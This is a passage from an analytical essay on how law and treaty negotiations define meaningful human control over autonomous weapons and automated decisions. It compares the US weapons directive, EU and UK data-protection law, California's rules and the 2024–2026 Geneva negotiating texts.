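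Averaging across operators could hide a sharp threshold in each one. Suppose ten operators each catch 90% of the machine's mistakes if they have enough time and none if they don't. One needs 10 seconds, the next 20, and so on up to 100. With 50 seconds per target, the group catches 45% of mistakes on average, and with 60 seconds it catches 54%. The average rises steadily with time, although each operator's catch rate jumps at a single point. To see those jumps, researchers would have to test each operator many times. Telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 60% with ordinary statistical confidence takes nearly 400 planted mistakes at each time limit.

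If all operators' ability to catch the machine's mistakes dropped sharply at about the same review time, lawmakers would have a good reason to set the minimum above it. If that point differed between operators, a single minimum would be too short for some and needlessly long for others, and it would make more sense to test each operator than to set a minimum time. If control declined gradually as review time shrank, the data would show how many more mistakes operators catch with each extra minute, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much time to require.

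An operator can also wait out a time limit without looking. A rule based on the catch rate would be harder for an inattentive operator to satisfy. It could forbid an army to rely on human approval unless its operators, at their normal pace and workload, had rejected some minimum share of realistic planted mistakes. It would also need to limit how many correct recommendations they reject, since an operator who refused everything would catch every mistake. And it would have to require that they see some evidence the machine hasn't used, because otherwise even a careful operator can only repeat its error, as the Patriot crew did when they took the Tornado's silence as confirmation.

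## Two kinds of rule already in force: the US weapons directive and data-protection law

A law can require a restaurant kitchen to keep hot food above 63 degrees, or to keep it safe. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or inspector decides after the act what a standard required. Rules take more work to write and less to apply, so they are most worthwhile for situations that are common and similar to one another.

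A minimum catch rate for operators would be a rule. The United States has instead governed autonomous weapons since 2012 by a standard that treats human control as a matter of degree. Data-protection law uses a threshold to decide when a person's part in a decision about a loan or a job is too slight to count. A threshold can be set by a standard as well as by a rule. For example, a ban on serving "unsafe" food separates what may be served from what may not, without specifying a temperature.

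### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The published revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), an American defence think tank, noted that this wording had not changed since 2012. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year.

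The American working paper of 2018 explains that the directive uses the flexible term "appropriate", without naming a level, because no single amount of human judgement suits every context. The right amount may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person. For example, a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles might appropriately leave each shot to the machine, but a crew about to strike a building should probably look at it first.

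The directive mainly regulates what a weapon's design must *allow*. An operator who approves every strike without looking may be using a weapon that allows her to exercise ample judgement. Other provisions partly address this by requiring the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgement, and by requiring "appropriate care" from anyone who uses the weapon. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a defence bill approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 would go further by requiring the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" this judgement.

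### Three officials in place of a line

The phrase doesn't show which weapons fail, so officials have to decide this through a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

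The officials verify seven points at each review. At the first, for example, the design must allow appropriate levels of judgement and take account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and lawyers must have done a preliminary review. At the second, the Pentagon must have *demonstrated* that the weapon's interface, training and doctrine allow that judgement. The weapon must meet every point, so excellent testing can't make up for a missing legal review. But the word "appropriate" lets the officials weigh factors against each other within the first point. They could decide either way on whether a commander's careful planning makes up for her inability to recall the weapon.

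The main exemption from this review is for defences that an operator supervises and that protect bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make a similar exception, but their default is that a human must choose the target, whereas the directive's default is review by three officials.

The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which gives it a fairly sharp line after all. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A commander who sends a missile at a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group. If she sends it to find any tank of a particular model, the weapon selects the targets, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

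The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less sharp when a weapon could operate as either. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous one by what its makers *intend* it to do. Suppose a drone can find and attack vehicles unaided, but its manual tells the crew to pick each target. The drone seems to fit both definitions, and whether it needs the senior review may depend on the manual. The directive also forbids commanders to use such a weapon outside its approved role, so a crew that ignored the manual would break a rule. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

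Wherever exactly this line falls, it determines who must review a weapon, and the directive does not prohibit weapons that cross it. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who had earlier written about meaningful human control with Scharre, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that the senior reviewers are "ultimately making the call". The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

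### The case for a flexible standard

The US directive applies a single phrase to everything from a ship's missile defence to a loitering munition. If the 2012 directive had set a minimum number of seconds or a maximum search area, the figure would have been too strict for some weapons and too lax for others, and would have needed repeated revision. Reviewers who apply a standard can also reject a weapon that would satisfy any list of requirements, such as a munition that has a good interface, thorough tests and a working abort switch but is unsuitable for use in a crowded city.

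American allies use similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, cites British policy on "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's defence ministry also says it achieves meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". This keeps the wording campaigners wanted but lets the amount of involvement vary with context.

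The directive also sets some fixed requirements. Operators must be able to understand the interface and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input. Firlej and Taeihagh regard that last requirement as a classic case of direct control in a policy otherwise concerned mostly with design. These provisions set minimums for the causal and epistemic components. But the time and the area depend on what the commander intends, so a swarm that searches a province for three weeks can meet the requirement if the commander intended it to.

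### No level is too low

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for repeating the 2012 phrase "appropriate levels" without clarifying it. The glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "operating state", but not "appropriate levels". International humanitarian law still applies. Like Crootof's floor, it protects civilians but does not clearly require any particular amount of human judgement.

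A standard without a minimum can also be applied differently over time without any change in its wording. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That could mean moving from level 3 to level 4 on Sharkey's ladder. The AI-initiated systems are a future prospect, and a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Still, officials could cite the standard of appropriate human judgement either to approve such a system or to reject it.

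Other standards become more precise with use. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to so many accidents that a lawyer can often predict the result of the next one. The directive doesn't require the three officials to publish their decisions or give reasons, so outsiders can't learn from past reviews what counts as "appropriate". Pentagon reviewers may well have developed a consistent practice, but an engineer at a new company or a foreign government would not know what it was.

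A procedure also needs people to carry it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The office that helps teach these tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The audit did not examine the senior weapons review, and some projects were at an early stage, so it shows only that a related set of flexible commitments was poorly staffed. Liang adds that the 2027 budget request would make a two-thirds cut to the operational testing office,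 on which the weapons review depends heavily.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive binds only the Defense Department, and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

The Senate bill tries to repair the standard by keeping the word "appropriate" and adding minimum requirements. Systems would have to permit human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe for manual control, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each selection of targets. For one decision, the bill sets an absolute rule instead of a matter of degree. It forbids AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, evidently on the view that the answer should be the same in every context. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, so the Senate's requirements may not survive.

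### A clause that borrows its threshold

Early in 2026 the same question came up in contracts for AI models. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. By October an appeals court had upheld its blacklisting, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The White House memorandum now directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

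Anthropic wanted the contract itself to set a threshold, while OpenAI accepted one set elsewhere. OpenAI's published account of its agreement with the Pentagon quotes a clause that bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons in any case where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

Contracts often borrow a threshold from another rule. A builder may promise to follow the fire code without copying it into the contract, and the promise means something because the code specifies how wide the stairs must be. OpenAI's clause bars the system from independently directing a use if a law or policy requires human control over that use, so it forbids nothing where no law or policy does.

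The directive, the most obvious source of such a requirement, never uses the phrase "human control", and American officials have long preferred "judgment". If the clause is read literally, the directive might therefore never trigger it. On a more generous reading, the clause covers the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it is then exactly as vague as the directive. OpenAI said that the contract refers to the policies as they stood when the parties signed it, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. But the directive in force at signing sets no minimum level of human judgment.

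### "Solely" and the token gesture

Companies that use computers to make decisions about people have a strong reason to claim that a human was involved. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. A company may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

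Under joint guidance that the EU's data-protection regulators finalised in February 2018, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person is involved. Otherwise, a bank could avoid these rules by paying someone to press a button whenever the computer rejected an applicant. Oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's output without any actual influence on the result doesn't count as oversight.

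The regulators thus had to solve the problem of nominal human involvement, and their solution is in effect a threshold with several minimum requirements, all of which must be met. A reviewer who has full authority but doesn't understand the file fails, and so does one who understands perfectly but can't change the outcome, like the operator watching the bus.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided SCHUFA, a case about the German credit agency of that name, which calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

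The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the score had counted only as preparation, the applicant would have been left with a bank that couldn't explain it and an agency that said it didn't have to.

On this approach, a machine's output isn't necessarily advice just because a person acts after it. If officers attack nearly everyone on a program's list, one could argue by analogy that the program made each decision when it added the name. That would support Wood's worry about recommendation software, and an army could not cite an approval as proof that people chose the target.

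But "draws strongly" measures how far the result depends on the output, much like Douer and Meyer's measure of the human's share. It therefore also treats a careful expert with an excellent machine like someone who never looks at the output. This mistake does little harm in a credit case, where treating the score as a decision gives the applicant more rights against the agency. It would do more harm in a weapons treaty that prohibited attacks decided by machines, because an army could violate the treaty by improving its software.

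### Britain and California

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets the threshold in statute. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, produced the decision. It also lets ministers make regulations specifying kinds of case that do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement. Parliament has in effect written a standard and allowed the government to turn parts of it into rules later. Ministers could use this power to exclude a form of human review that proves to be a sham, but they could also declare a cursory review sufficient.

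Falling below the British threshold triggers safeguards, such as a right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene, but it no longer makes most decisions unlawful. The limits are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. The threshold determines which procedure applies, much as it does in the American directive.

California's privacy agency was more specific about human involvement. Its regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision about matters such as lending, housing or employment. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

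An earlier draft of California's rule would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency dropped this, so the rule and the SCHUFA judgment can lead to opposite results. A loan officer who reads each file carefully and still follows the score 98 times in 100 has made human decisions under California's rule, which depends on what the officer does. In Europe the score itself may count as an automated decision, because the Court considered what usually happens to people with a bad score.

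| Test | Causal | Epistemic | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' guidance | Authority to change the decision, and actual influence on it | Competence, and consideration of all relevant data | Only as far as authority implies it |
| SCHUFA | How strongly the result depends on the score | Not tested | Not tested |
| UK Act | Depends on "meaningful", with profiling as one factor | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" |
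| California | Authority to make or change the decision | Can interpret the output, and analyses it with other information | The change must be open to her on the basis of her own analysis |

California's test is the closest of these to the revised reason test, which treats involvement as nominal if the human could not have recognised a reason to refuse and acted on it. California's is slightly stricter, because the person must also carry out the review. An expert who could spot every error but has stopped looking would pass the reason test and fail California's.

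None of the four texts mentions time. They also do not protect a reviewer whose employer penalises her for disagreeing with the computer, unless a court finds that she lacked real authority. These omissions may be tolerable in an office, because an employee can usually leave a difficult file until the next morning.

### Two disputes over real reviewers

Judges have disagreed about whether the same reviewers played a meaningful part in decisions. Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged possible fraud, and the drivers argued that the decisions had been automated. Uber replied that a specialist team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's argument. In April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role in the decisions was much more than purely symbolic.

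The difference lay largely in who had the burden of proof. A driver can't see what happens on a reviewer's screen, so he will nearly always lose if he has to prove that the review was a formality. The appeal court expected the company to show that the review was real. A second reviewer adds little if everyone depends on the same source, as they did at the Patriot posts.

Austria's public employment service planned to use an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups by their prospects, which would affect the help they received. The data-protection authority banned this in 2020, but a court lifted the ban a few months later because counsellors would make the final decision. In December 2023, shortly after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back. It held that the counsellor's role does not settle the case if the algorithm determines the group in practice.

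In both cases, evidence of what reviewers do counts for more than evidence of what their instructions let them do. The same distinction divided the Israeli military from Abraham's sources. The main clause of the American directive requires only a design that *allows* judgement, while the Austrian court went on to ask whether reviewers exercise it.

### What does not carry over to weapons

None of these laws was written for targeting, and they all rely on steps taken after the decision, such as appeals. Suppose 10% of a lender's automated refusals are mistaken, reviewers catch a fifth of the mistakes, and appeals correct half of the rest. Then 4% of the refusals are mistakes that nobody corrects. Without appeals the figure would be 8%, and reviewers would have to catch three-fifths of the mistakes to bring it back to 4%. Because a strike cannot be appealed, a review thin enough to be acceptable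 for loans may be far too thin for weapons, even if the reviewers are equally attentive.

A lender can also reverse its mistake, though often incompletely. A person wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house she wanted, but she can still get a mortgage. An operator who kills someone by mistake can't correct it. "Reject if in doubt" is therefore a sensible default for an attack but not for a loan, where a wrongful refusal is itself the harm. The default is less clearly sensible for a crew defending a ship, because the consequences of holding fire may be just as irreversible.

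Data-protection law also depends on someone making a complaint. The applicant in the SCHUFA case knew that the bank had refused the loan and where the score had come from. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had used her data. The family of a man killed in an air strike may never learn whether software selected him, and probably no court could order the army to tell them. The people best placed to challenge the human's part in the decision are therefore unlikely to be able to do so, and another body would have to check the records without waiting for a complaint. That body could use the Senate bill's records of target selection and its proposed repository of failures and near misses.

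A weapons rule could still borrow California's three requirements for systems that give a person a recommendation. It would also have to require enough time for the review, protect operators who refuse, and make the army prove that the review was genuine. Such a rule would not help much with a munition that finds its own target six hours after launch. No one has an output to interpret at that moment, so the strike would count as automated under the California test, whether or not the commander's choice of area, time and target had already given her enough control.

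## The Geneva negotiating text, 2024 to 2026

The experts who meet in Geneva discuss weapons such as munitions that find their own targets hours after launch. From 2024 to 2026 they worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as states commented on it. Their task was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The section on human control began as a ban and ended as a requirement that people exercise judgement.

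### From a ban to a need

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Someone with a threshold account would choose much the same wording, because control is either appropriate to the context or it isn't, and if it isn't, the commander may not use the weapon. The term "context-appropriate" allows the threshold to differ between settings, as it does in Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules.

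Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists further versions of the text from March, May and September 2025 in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). By 18 December 2025, the text no longer included the ban. The GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed instead that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL.

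The December draft also allows states to use the weapons only in accordance with IHL, so the ban might seem to survive by implication. If P means that a use is permitted, L that it complies with the law and C that it is under appropriate human control, the argument is

P → L and L → C, therefore ¬C → ¬P

The weak step is L → C. The draft makes control necessary to *ensure* compliance, but an attack can comply even if nothing ensured that it would. For example, a weapon that nobody controls may destroy one tank and harm no civilians. Under the November wording, the commander who released that weapon has broken the rule whatever it hits. Under the December wording, a court would have to find some other breach, probably of the duty to take precautions.

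The prohibitions in the December draft depend on the law and on the weapon's effects. States may not use weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that they cannot use lawfully for some other reason. They also may not use a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This second prohibition sets a minimum for both the epistemic and the causal component, since somebody has to be able to foresee the effects and limit them.

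For everything that passes, states "should ensure" judgement and control through five measures, introduced by "inter alia":

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- effects that the users can adequately anticipate and control, including through limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
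- no significant change to the mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets

The measures touch on all three components of control, but the "and/or" in the fourth makes it easy to satisfy. A munition that self-destructs after six hours meets it, even if no one could have recalled it before then.

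Some participants in the consultations on this draft objected that the ban was missing. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation insisted that states should prohibit systems that don't allow for meaningful or context-appropriate human control, and others wanted earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability restored.

### What counts as context

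States disagreed about what "context-appropriate" meant. For an online consultation in 2025, the chair asked them whether people must always control a weapon directly while it selects and engages a target, or may sometimes control it indirectly beforehand. He also asked which factors should decide the "necessary amount and timing" of judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. His wording implies that control is a quantity and that each context requires a minimum of it. The United States and Russia objected that year that "context-appropriate" had no settled meaning, and states were still debating its meaning in September, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

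Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the chair's attention to the idea, which it considers related to meaningful human control, but rejected the question's premise that context should determine how much control is enough. In its view, the level of control people have over a weapon should determine the contexts in which they may use it.

Starting from the context and looking for enough control seems at first to be equivalent to starting from the control and looking for a suitable context. Suppose that context x requires a level of control r(x), and that an army may use a weapon whenever its people's control over it, c, is at least r(x). Both methods then produce the same list of permitted uses.

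The difference is in what people may include in x. Suppose an enemy jams all radio signals along a front, so operators lose contact with their drones. A general who starts from the context could argue that it includes the jamming, and that control without a data link is appropriate where no link is possible. He would then be lowering r(x) because control was hard to get. If he starts from the control he has, the jamming is a reason to keep the drones away from villages or on the ground. Human Rights Watch's order is therefore safer, although a treaty could provide the same protection by stating that difficulty in exercising control is not a reason to require less of it.

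### Six hours over a valley

By the last session, in September 2026, states were arguing less about how much control people must have than about when they must have it. For example, a commander might send a munition to search a valley for tanks for six hours, with good reason to believe that the valley is empty of civilians. The munition destroys itself when the six hours are up. Nobody can contact it after launch, so she cannot call off the search if some villagers come home in the third hour.

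On 1 September the delegations discussed a proposal by the chair, which is partly recorded in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The transcript was made by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. Under the proposal, human beings would exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the attack will comply with the law, based on its anticipated effects. Ireland wanted a stronger version that would also require people to remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation.

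Singapore objected that this wording seems to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the notion of autonomy and which no army could put into practice. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human has time to intervene meaningfully. Israel worried that even the chair's milder wording, "provided they determine", might require a human decision about each use. It wanted people to be able to exercise judgement through the system's design and operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the system. It also wanted the paragraph to address the lawful outcome rather than the decision process that leads to it. Three days later, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the text should be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase.

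In Israel's view, a commander meets her obligations at launch, as long as the strikes turn out to be lawful. Norway thought this would not always be enough. Its delegate thought the chair's wording suggested that a determination before activation is enough, whereas the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess as circumstances change. He said Ireland's phrase meant that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, the person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, and he denied that it meant constant control.

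Norway's reading answers Singapore's example fairly well. An officer makes her judgement when she switches on an air-defence battery, and the law can hardly require a new one in the few seconds before a missile arrives. But the example doesn't support the case for the munition over the valley. Three hours is long enough for the facts to change and somebody to notice, and the commander who hears over the radio about the villagers cannot act on the news.

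Pakistan's delegate made the same point by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the text requires only care, a commander who thought hard before launch has met it, whatever her weapon could do afterwards. He also objected to the word "provided", because the determination could become a substitute for control instead of the reason for it. Redrafting the sentence would fix the second problem, so the first is more important. It shows that a rule about judgement alone covers the epistemic component and part of the normative one, but leaves the causal component to depend on the army's choice of equipment.

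Canada took a middle position. Its delegate wanted human judgement to determine both how much control a situation requires and whether that control is direct or indirect. A commander would therefore have to decide whether six hours without contact is acceptable in a particular valley. This position treats control as a matter of degree, but makes human judgement about it a yes-or-no requirement. Its weakness is that the person who wants to launch also decides how much control the launch needs.

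Bangladesh and Nigeria were concerned about nominal human involvement. Bangladesh feared that the words "directly or indirectly" would let the human role become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria asked for control that remains sufficient to enable an informed judgement. Neither proposed a test for distinguishing a sufficient role from a procedural one, but "sufficient" at least implies a minimum, unlike "directly or indirectly".

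### Where to put the word "human"

In 2024 the draft referred to "human control and judgement". By December 2025 the wording was "human judgement and control", and in September 2026 the chair proposed "control and human judgement". An adjective before two nouns usually applies to both, so "human" probably covers both control and judgement in the first two versions, but in the chair's proposal it applies only to judgement.

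Pakistan's delegate said that this could be read to mean that a machine could control itself, although people limit the area and duration, set the target profile and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended the session, reports a similar complaint from Egypt. With control first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. She lists the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea as supporters of the new order, and Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China as defenders of the old one.

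Britain supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Many of the others are technical, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary. Israel also supported it, arguing that "human judgement and control", read as a single concept, suggests somebody supervising the weapon all the time. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one, because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

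For most weapons the order makes little practical difference, because a boundary that the commander sets in software is both a limit on the weapon and a limit she chose. The order matters when the weapon is allowed to change that boundary on its own. The chair's draft ruled out certain changes to a mission unless a human made or authorised them. Israel proposed ruling out only changes that would violate IHL, arguing that a system may lawfully update itself within legal and technical constraints that people set beforehand.

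Suppose the munition finds no tanks in the valley and extends its search to the next one, which is also empty. It has broken no rule of IHL, so Israel's wording would allow the change. Under the chair's wording, someone would have had to authorise it. The commander's choice of area was nearly all the control she had, and under Israel's wording a machine could change it without her approval. Türkiye read the same provision more narrowly than Israel did. It accepted autonomous functions such as navigation and self-protection within parameters that a human had already authorised, so the munition could evade a missile but could not extend its search to a new valley.

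### Control over effects

The ICRC tried to avoid the argument about constant control by changing what people have to control. Its delegate told the session that IHL requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Similarly, a farmer who knows that his fence is sound and that no footpath crosses the field controls whom his bull can hurt, even though he doesn't control what it does all day.

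To achieve this, the ICRC would have states first prohibit the systems that are hardest to control and then require a set of measures for the rest. Diplomats call a combination of prohibitions and regulations the "two-tier approach". Switzerland named it as one of its tests for an acceptable text.

The draft report of July 2026 still included a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep that ban and to add one on autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The wording of the proposed addition resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

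The ICRC defends the second ban by saying it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. A soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be wounded or have his hands up. The ICRC adds that police forces might start to use the weapons and that armed groups might acquire them. The ban is a sharp threshold, but it doesn't measure control. A commander with perfect information about an empty desert would break it by sending a weapon after enemy soldiers there. The ICRC can accept banning that use if such deserts are rare and commanders often wrongly believe they are in one. Someone who thinks such deserts are common and such mistakes rare would prefer to judge each case.

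Among objects, the ICRC wants to limit the weapons to things that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their purpose, use or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a day and then returns to its ordinary route before the weapon strikes it. A tank doesn't turn back into a bus, so a commander who launches at tanks needs less up-to-date knowledge than one who launches at vehicles carrying troops. The limit on targets makes up for some of her ignorance. It can't make up for all of it, because a tank may be standing next to a school. (The working paper cites the December 2025 draft as a version that contained this limit, but that draft refers only to "military objects".)

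The second layer consists of measures much like those of December 2025. The ICRC's delegate called them a minimum baseline and said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary. The delegate added that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds". They set no maximum area or number of hours.

The ICRC proposes minimum requirements for every weapon without fixing how strict they must be. Every weapon must have a time limit, for instance, but that measure alone would allow a limit of three weeks. The acceptable length depends on the first layer's ban on unpredictable effects. If a commander can anticipate what her munition will do in a given valley for two hours but not for six, then six hours is too long for her, there, on that day. A better-informed commander might be allowed four. This is a reasonable way to draft for weapons as different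 as a torpedo and a swarm, but it makes the strictness of the measures depend almost entirely on the ban. If a state weakened the ban, the measures would remain but would require little.

### The text that the experts adopted

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft, and on the last day the states party to the convention moved to a closed room. The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting overrun without officially ending late. He therefore dates the report 4 September, although Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported the agreement on the 5th.

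The new word order stayed. In return, Ireland and Norway got a sentence they had pressed for all week, which OhmyNews quotes in English: "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People need to use that judgement to determine the measures necessary to ensure compliance with applicable IHL, and they must also "implement such measures in practice".

| | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
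|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| What people have to do | Assess the legal obligations, and ensure control through measures that include five named ones | Judge which measures compliance requires, and carry them out |
| Law to comply with | International law, in particular IHL | IHL, or, in the chair's summary, international law applicable in armed conflict |
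| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References removed |

Human Rights Watch lists the removals and blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on them. The report also omits the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation had tried to keep two of these by asking only that a system be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement. That wording would have based the required level of predictability and explainability on what a person needs in order to decide. Without it, more depends on the general rule that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects.

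The adopted sentence is close to Canada's position. Somebody either exercised judgement about the necessary measures and put them into effect or did not, but the amount of control depends on that judgement. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on fails this test because she exercises no judgement. An army that writes a limit on search time into its manual but doesn't set it in the weapon also fails, because it hasn't put the measure into effect.

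Whether the commander over the valley complies with the sentence depends on the word "necessary". If it means the measures she judged necessary, she complies, because she considered the risk and set a six-hour limit. If it means the measures that really were necessary, and sparing the villagers required a data link, she fails, however carefully she thought. The second reading fits the words better, because to *determine* what is necessary means finding it out rather than deciding it. That reading also gives Pakistan most of the capacity it asked for. But a government that prefers the first reading can point out that IHL normally judges commanders on the information they had at the time.

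The verb "need to" was also chosen carefully. Two days earlier, the chair had said he was deleting a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully, because some delegations would not accept "shall", the language of treaties, and "should" risked watering down duties that already exist (United Nations, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. "Need to" avoids choosing between "shall" and "should" because it states a requirement but leaves open whether anyone is legally bound by it.

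The definition also changed. It sets a threshold of its own, because the other provisions don't apply to a weapon outside it. The report uses "specific group of targets" for something a human has chosen, but Pakistan, the ICRC and others wanted "group of specific targets". They feared that a government could describe everyone who matches a profile as a specific group, and so exclude from the definition a weapon that picks people out of a crowd by their clothing.

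They lost, but before the adoption the chair read out an understanding that meets much of their concern. Under it, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it finds the members, it is still an autonomous weapon. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and that the negotiating group had considered and rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack targets unaided is therefore covered even if its manual requires the crew to pick each one. OhmyNews concludes that the wording leaves room for widespread indiscriminate killing. That seems too strong given the chair's statement, though a spoken understanding is easier to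 ignore than a sentence in the text.

### The choices for a drafter

Several disputes that delegations treated as one are separate choices, and the positions on control favour different answers to them.

| | Single threshold | Pure scale | Floors with a scale above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit or regulate | Prohibit every use below the line | Regulate every use | Prohibit uses below any floor, regulate the rest |
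| List of measures | Closed, so that an army knows when it has done enough | Open | Closed for the floors, open for anything further |
| How many measures apply | All, or enough to reach a total | Whichever help most in the circumstances | All the floors, and others where they help |
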